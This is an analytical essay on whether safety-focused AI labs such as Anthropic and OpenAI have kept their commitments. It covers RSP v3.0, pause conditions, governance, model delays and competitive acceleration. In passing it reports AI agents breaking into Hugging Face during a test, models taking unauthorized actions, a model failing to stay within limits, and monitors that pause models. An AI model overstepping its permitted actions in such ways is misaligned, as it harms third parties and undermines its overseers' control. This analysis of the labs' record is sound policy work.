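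Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. It argued, for instance, that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk of terrorists misusing it. Other revisions, such as a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, made the policy stricter. Still, Anthropic changed a security standard a week before it took effect, as a company would if it could not meet the old one in time, and outsiders had no way to rule that out.

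Anthropic also gave itself more freedom to respond to rivals by widening an exception to its pause rule, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

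### Version 3.0

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are inadequate | Do not train or deploy the model | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
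| Security against theft by powerful states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher | Show that the risks are acceptable | No equivalent requirement |
| AI that could double the pace of progress | Stricter safeguards | Published safety goals, with stronger safeguards recommended for the industry |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |

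Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two narrow situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation people fear most.

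In return, the company promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic judged that it had met one of these self-imposed goals almost three months early, having built an automated system by October 2026 for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards.

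Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement of version 3.0 (2026). First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that better models appear before they end. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had found that the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

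Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to take very costly precautions or stop. This problem was pressing by 10 February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher but said it was getting harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. It did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, so it had not simply ignored the danger.

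Anthropic has revised its policy since version 3.0. In April 2026 it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. It later changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In February, a model would have crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced expert team. Under the July 2026 version, the model has to be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the new definition fits the threat better. It also looks harder to meet, though this has little effect on the company's own safeguards, which are similar above and below the threshold.

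### Whether a lone pause would help

The best defence of version 3.0 is that keeping the old promise could have made the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do some of its research. Something similar happened in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

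Safety rules written early can also be wrong. In 2023, language models mostly answered questions in a chat window, and nobody knew which tests would matter once the models could act on their own. A company that followed its original rules exactly might spend scarce time on the wrong precautions.

Under the break-even formula used to compare careful and careless laboratories, the case for breaking a promise to pause can be strong. Suppose again that the rival's risk is 20%, and that Anthropic's is 10% with a 30% chance of leading. Anthropic's presence then lowers total risk by 3 percentage points. A long pause might halve its own risk to 5% but cut its chance of leading to 10%, reducing the benefit to 1.5 points. Breaking the promise would then be worthwhile unless the pause persuaded others to take more care or bought valuable time.

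But whether the company should continue depends on how dangerous the rival is, and the company estimating that risk is the one that wants to continue. If the rival's risk is 12% instead of 20%, continuing is worth 0.6 points and pausing is worth 0.7, so the company should pause.

Critics say that companies could use the existence of less careful competitors to excuse any retreat from a safety commitment, because there will nearly always be such a competitor. Mowshowitz complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei rules out doing very much because others will go ahead regardless. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely, but he has not said what evidence would convince him.

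Other laboratories have also made their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce this publicly and to remain more protective than that competitor. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its safeguards might depend on what the rest of the field did. Conditional promises can help rivals cooperate if each can see that the others are keeping theirs, but if each waits for the others to act first, none of them has to act.

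Anthropic's policy partly answers the objection. If Anthropic justifies a dangerous model mainly by citing the risks others pose, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in a written report that both its board and its trust have to approve. This makes the excuse harder to use casually. However, the company chooses what to redact, and the policy requires outside review only when a highly capable model is involved and the redactions are significant.

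Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came round to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still blame the company for letting people think the old promise was firmer than it was, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing similar reports. They also say Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he writes that nothing in the new version is a commitment. That goes too far, since Anthropic did commit to keep its ASL-3 protections and publish the reports. But he is right that if Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe what safety requires, Anthropic is by its own account not doing enough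 when it does less.

The policy also acknowledges that the situation Anthropic feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind, before it faced that choice. Restraint may also cost less than Anthropic assumed. Hindustan Times argued in September 2026 that slower progress would barely affect revenue, because Anthropic's models were already more than good enough for most business customers. When the company paused the general release of new advanced models that November, its shares jumped, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. However, a short pause by a company with popular products is weak evidence about the effects of a long one, and Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve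 safety*.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the companies created this trap themselves. He argued that if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, their rivals would have had to keep them too. Anthropic supported some laws, but its own reasoning suggests it should have pushed harder for rules that bind everyone.

### Boards and trusts

Non-profit control and independent trusts are supposed to stop a company from dropping its promises when they become inconvenient. OpenAI's non-profit board publicly used its power once, on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal right to fire him, but the staff and investors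 could make the company worthless if it did.

OpenAI's legal status as a non-profit had a more lasting effect in 2025. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could object when OpenAI planned to end non-profit control, and the company changed its plan. This is the clearest case on record of such a governance structure changing a major decision, and the structure worked because public officials could enforce it. OpenAI also has a safety committee that can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever done so.

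Anthropic's equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it appoints could. In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. Amodei, as chief executive, would break a tie among the six remaining directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). While the seat was empty, the trust's three directors therefore could not outvote him if the other two sided with him.

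No published account describes the trust overruling Anthropic's management, though the trustees may have changed decisions in private. Under the RSP, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trustees could not veto the decision to drop the pause. Since April 2026, they have been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The agreement that governs the trust is secret. Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but outsiders do not know how large that majority must be.

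Anthropic's stock market listing makes its governance more important. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that the company expected to ask investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Its filing warned them that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders control most ordinary votes, which protects them from impatient shareholders but does not stop them from departing from the mission themselves. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both are trust appointees with long experience of running large organisations,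 and neither is an AI researcher.

### Companies that promised less

Counting broken safety commitments makes idealistic laboratories look worse than companies that made no commitments, because those companies have none to break. Comparing idealistic laboratories with less idealistic companies helps show how much of the retreat from safety commitments comes from competition alone.

Competition can also weaken promises that have no connection to a safety mission. Meta did not set out to make AI safe, and its best-known promise was about openness. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued for letting anyone download advanced models. A year later, as he spent heavily to catch up with OpenAI and Google, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released that way. He cited safety, but keeping a model private also protects a commercial advantage.

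Companies that promised less have not been more careful either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published very little about safety tests. That July xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic called reckless. xAI published one in August. The year before, xAI, Meta and 14 other companies had signed voluntary commitments in Seoul, but xAI was late to finish the safety framework they required. The Future of Life Institute's safety index has ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above xAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

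This comparison suggests that competition is the main reason companies weaken their promises, and that a safety mission leads companies to start out more careful and often to stay more careful than the others after they retreat. The firms also differ in size, customers and national laws, so mission can't explain all of the difference. But a safety mission also gives those who believe in it another argument for retreating. Anthropic could say that keeping its promise to pause might endanger everyone, while Zuckerberg could say only that closing a model was good for Meta or its users.

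## How safety motivation restrains developers

A safety mission can protect the public in several ways. A developer worried about safety may hold back a model that would sell well. Rivals may copy the precaution to keep staff and customers who value it. Lawmakers can then require it of everyone, and companies that already do it will resist less. A warning is also more believable when the person giving it stands to lose money.

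These effects can build on one another. Suppose one company lets independent testers work in its offices, which makes its models somewhat safer. If two rivals follow, a legislator can point to three companies that do this and remain in business, which makes it much harder to argue that a rule requiring it is unworkable. In the break-even formula, most of this effect is part of i, the careful entrant's influence on its rivals. A laboratory with enough influence could therefore lower total risk even if it never led the field.

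### The race to the top

Amodei calls this strategy the race to the top, and he gave his fullest account of it on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that it means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help outsiders supervise the industry.

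Amodei describes the competition for staff in most detail. He says many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail".

This is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and a company that keeps losing them for the same reason can see what to change. But Amodei names no example of X, so outsiders cannot check whether any rival changed a policy because of it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about. Even then, a rival misled into adopting a good safeguard would still have that safeguard.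 The larger weakness is that recruits can reward only the practices they have heard of, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

### Models held back

In 2019, before Anthropic existed, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, and released the model in stages over the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, while Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, argued publicly for caution.

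Anthropic did something similar when it delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, Amodei said in early 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the company waited because the technology was so new that his staff were unsure how safe it was, and because they did not know if they wanted to be the ones to "kick off a race". ChatGPT came out first, and he said the delay had real commercial consequences.

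The race began in November 2022 anyway, so Anthropic's delay can have postponed it by only a few months. It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up, because it was a small company and might not have had the computing power to serve as many users as ChatGPT attracted.

The best-documented case is Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave access to only about forty other companies, but an unauthorised group reached the model on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

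Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the February date, but they could see that the model was not on general sale in April and May. Anthropic released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, in June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so officials evidently thought the danger remained.

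### Slower training

Other delays followed accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

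Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. The company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its previous work. Both companies built new monitoring tools. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's tool alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the model if nobody resolves the alert in time.

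These pauses are weak evidence of what a safety mission adds, because a company without one would also tighten its security after its software broke into someone else's computers. The shelved release is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready, though fear of lawsuits could have led to the same decision.

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, though Amodei says no incident or suspected incident caused the delay. The company promised to wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. In the meantime, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial"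 because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. However, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its share prospectus, where it said it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors. A company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so some delay almost certainly happened.

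The blog also points out that Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and updated Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay, but funds tracking a major share index had to buy them that day, so the rise does not show that investors thought the delay would cost nothing.

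Anthropic's smallest sacrifice is to wait 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits would add up to 84 days. The actual delay may be shorter, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for capability research during each wait. If a new model would make this research 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so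 each wait would delay researchers by about 2.3 days. Over six generations, the total delay would be two weeks. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the total would be six weeks.

The wait is also hard to check. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Amodei has not said that anyone outside the company will inspect records of how staff used the model during those two weeks. A rule like this could still serve as a trial run for a law, since it would show whether a company can separate exempt research from the rest.

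### Refusing military work

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance is the easiest sacrifice to verify, because the Pentagon confirmed it. Anthropic lost the contract and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The refusal showed that Anthropic would accept a loss, but it did much less to change what the military could do, because OpenAI took a deal within hours.

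It also covered only some military work. When reporters asked Amodei about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company that does not know how a customer uses its system cannot enforce limits on that use very well. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

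### OpenAI's published losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for how well its models had learned during pretraining. Publishing them gave OpenAI's rivals information that companies normally keep secret.

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 10 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of 0. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models, which are far better at hacking and mathematics, have losses below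 0.8.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. He expects new abilities to appear as losses fall to between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Publishing the figures helped competitors see where OpenAI stood and prompted at least one of them to share a figure of its own. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that Microsoft's model had a loss of 0.819 on the same data. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

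Loss would be a poor limit if developers used it alone. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself admits, including that training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

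The proposal also doesn't specify what safety milestone developers would have to reach or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI had suggested a similar idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which said developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. Three and a half years later, developers were still discussing whether to have a limit.

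### What rivals copied

Anthropic's best claim to have influenced its rivals is that they adopted safety frameworks after it did. In these documents, a company says which dangers it will test for and what it will do about them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first, and other leading companies followed with their own, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025, so Amodei overstated their speed when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had all followed within a few months.

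Government pressure explains part of the spread of safety frameworks. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In May 2024, Meta, xAI and others signed commitments in Seoul that required frameworks by a deadline officials had set, though Anthropic may have supplied the model they followed. By 2026 laws were adding to the pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral still had no full published framework nearly three years after Anthropic published its own, so Anthropic's example alone had not been enough to make them publish one.

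A system card is a report on a model's abilities, dangers and test results that a company publishes when it releases the model. System cards grew out of model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, mainly because they worried about software that worked worse for some groups of people than for others. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released a similar report with Claude 2 that July. Anthropic can therefore adopt good practices from others as well as spread its own, and such practices do not always begin with people who fear extinction.

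The clearest case of one company following another is more recent. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported giving independent evaluators access. OpenAI then made the same commitment. No law required it, and the White House accord that recommended similar steps came more than two weeks after Amodei's essay. But both companies had just had embarrassing accidents, so OpenAI had its own reasons to want an outsider's approval.

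Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Companies have also copied one another in backing away from commitments, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

### From voluntary practice to law

Legislators can more easily require safety frameworks when the biggest companies already publish them. The requirement then also binds companies that never cared about setting an example. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, did roughly this in 2025.

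Amodei also used the New York Times that year to attack a proposed ten-year ban on states regulating AI (Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, so his opposition is unlikely to have decided the outcome. But most large AI companies wanted fewer state laws, and having the head of a leading laboratory on their side helped the ban's opponents.

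His two essays in 2026 went further. The first called for embedded evaluators, for governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and for talks with China alongside continued limits on chip exports. The second proposed a federal law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- independent testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build the next ones
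- powers to slow the frontier when safeguards fall behind

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

This is much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic showed Congress in October. According to Tech Trenches, that draft let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may ask for less in private than in public. The next bill its lobbyists support will be better evidence of its position than either essay.

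Companies can also treat safety laws as paperwork. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will write one set of rules for the law and another for themselves. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold as SB 53, but start-ups dispute that exemptions for smaller companies protect them from extra work, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

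### Warnings from the people building it

A company at the frontier sees what its newest models can do before anyone else does, so it can warn the public earlier than an outside critic could. By September 2026, people at rival laboratories had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios called "pacing" a rather mild word and said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

The companies' calls for restraint have come with many conditions. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Since no company offered to go first, the offers commit them to little,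 though they could make a treaty easier if governments ever negotiated one.

Warnings are more useful when outsiders can test them. METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably because it was using AI in its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, because Anthropic let the evaluators in, lawmakers now have an outside estimate of the speedup, which they would otherwise know about only from Amodei's essays.

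### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American A-to-F scale. The overall score is out of 4.3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
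|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
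| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top three laboratories all had founders who worried about advanced AI from the start, which fits the view that safety motivation makes developers more careful. But Musk worried too, and his company xAI ranked below Meta, which never claimed such a mission. A founder's fear evidently does little unless it leads to a safety team, published tests and someone with the power to stop a release. No company, including the top three, scored above D+ for existential safety, the category that matters most to people who fear extinction. It covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI.

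The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and on what companies chose to tell them, and the institute had to assume that official reports were true. A company that publishes a lot therefore has an advantage over one that is equally careful but secretive. The reviewers could not measure safety culture or see how much companies spend to protect their models from theft. They considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the accidents, pauses and embedded evaluators that came later.

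The institute also campaigns, and several of its reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. The index is also limited as a measure of whether these laboratories made the world safer, because no grade reflects how much a company sped up its rivals. Anthropic could deserve its B for governance even if it has left everyone less time to prepare.

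### Pressure on the companies that listen

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm "the companies most capable of feeling shame". He thought these were the more careful ones, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their staff quit, he said, the lead would pass to companies that cared less. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

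Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much the extra years would help. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the risk is 10% if a careful company leads and 20% if a careless one does. Facebook's four extra years would then have to lower its risk by more than 10 percentage points, or 2.5 points a year. Alexander said that his dates were made up and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060. Over thirty years, a third of a point a year would be enough.

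Some evidence suggests that pressure works mainly on companies willing to listen. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. xAI had answered the previous survey but did not answer this one, and its overall grade fell from D to F. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. This supports Alexander's premise, but a company that adds a safeguard in response to criticism does not necessarily fall behind. Anthropic, for example, stayed at the frontier through a year of criticism and delays.

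Alexander returned to the subject in November 2026, arguing against the idea that laboratories should stop on their own and raise the alarm. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disagreed. Häggström, who sided with them, thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

Alexander's 2022 argument, if he is right, also gives a reason to avoid driving careful companies out of the lead once they exist, but doesn't justify starting another one. In the same post, he wrote that people worried about AI safety had started the best AI companies, and that OpenAI's creation had probably begun a race with DeepMind.

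## Estimating how much sooner AI arrived because of these actors

Scott Alexander has suggested that OpenAI's creation began a race with DeepMind. Testing this would require a comparison with a world in which OpenAI never existed, which nobody can observe. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who took a placebo, but there is no such control group for AI because it has had only one history.

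Three partial methods can still narrow the range of answers. Researchers can measure how long other developers took to build the same thing, examine how rivals behaved just before and after a laboratory acted, and ask whether cheaper chips and bigger budgets would have produced similar progress anyway. The results overlap, so adding them would count some months twice.

### The models that followed GPT-3

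GPT-3 is a good place to start because it was about ten times larger than any similar model before it and several of Anthropic's future founders helped build it. Over the next two years, several other developers published models at least as large. The table compares GPT-3 with three of them.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training finished | Published | Time after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
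| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Between October 2019 and May 2020 | May 2020 | – |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | Unknown | August 2021 | 14 months |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | December 2021 | 18 months |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Unknown | April 2022 | 22 months |

The Israeli company AI21 Labs published the first of these rivals to GPT-3, 14 months after GPT-3 came out. DeepMind had already trained a larger model, Gopher, but kept it private for a year. It finished Gopher 7 to 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3. The range is wide because OpenAI has never said exactly when it trained GPT-3, whose training data ran to October 2019.

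If OpenAI had never built GPT-3 and everyone else had done exactly what they did, a comparable model would have existed no more than 14 months later. This is an upper limit on GPT-3's direct effect. The true direct effect could be smaller, because other developers would have had more reason to hurry if they still had a chance to be first.

However, GPT-3 probably influenced what the other developers did. DeepMind put more resources into language models after GPT-3, and Geoffrey Irving had brought the case for scaling with him from OpenAI. AI21 Labs made Jurassic-1 almost the same size as GPT-3 and compared the two. The gap therefore mostly measures how long it takes to copy a model after someone has shown that it works. Without GPT-3, these companies might have started later and had more trouble convincing investors.

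Other developers were already scaling up language models before GPT-3. Nvidia announced a model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion six months later. If the largest models had kept doubling in size every six months, they would have reached GPT-3's size around October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI published it. Microsoft and Nvidia did announce a model with 530 billion parameters in October 2021. But the trend is based on only two models, and Nvidia had based its model on OpenAI's GPT-2, so the estimate doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI.

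Karen Hao's reporting suggests a longer delay. She concluded that no other company, including Google, was willing to spend freely on scaling until ChatGPT had succeeded. A critic of Anthropic's founders has guessed that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Release dates are not enough to derive that figure or rule it out.

Meta, a company with no safety mission, provides a rough comparison. In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, it released Llama 3.1, which it described as competitive with GPT-4. Meta had years of other laboratories' results to learn from, and it made AI a much higher priority after ChatGPT. Otherwise it would probably have taken longer.

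### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

Kevin Roose reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (New York Times, 2023) that in mid-November 2022, OpenAI's staff were preparing to release GPT-4 early the next year when an executive told them to release a free chatbot in two weeks. According to his sources, some of OpenAI's leaders worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and hoped that users' feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. Employees updated a chatbot they had already built, and OpenAI released it 13 days after the executive's instruction.

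Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel identified one of the rivals as Anthropic in The Atlantic in November 2023. They reported that OpenAI employees had heard rumours of a chatbot there, and that OpenAI's leaders then ordered a launch within weeks. Anthropic had in fact built Claude and was holding it back.

If this reporting is right, a careful laboratory can hurry its rivals with a product it has chosen not to release. Anthropic had delayed Claude partly to avoid starting a race, but a rumour that Claude existed was enough to worry OpenAI. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a 2023 paper that praised the delay for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused, but Anthropic may have contributed to that corner-cutting despite the delay.

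OpenAI had other rivals to worry about besides Anthropic. Google had been working on chatbots for years, and two of its former engineers had opened their own, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022. On 15 November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, though it withdrew the public demo three days later because the model made things up. OpenAI also wanted feedback, which might have been reason enough to launch.

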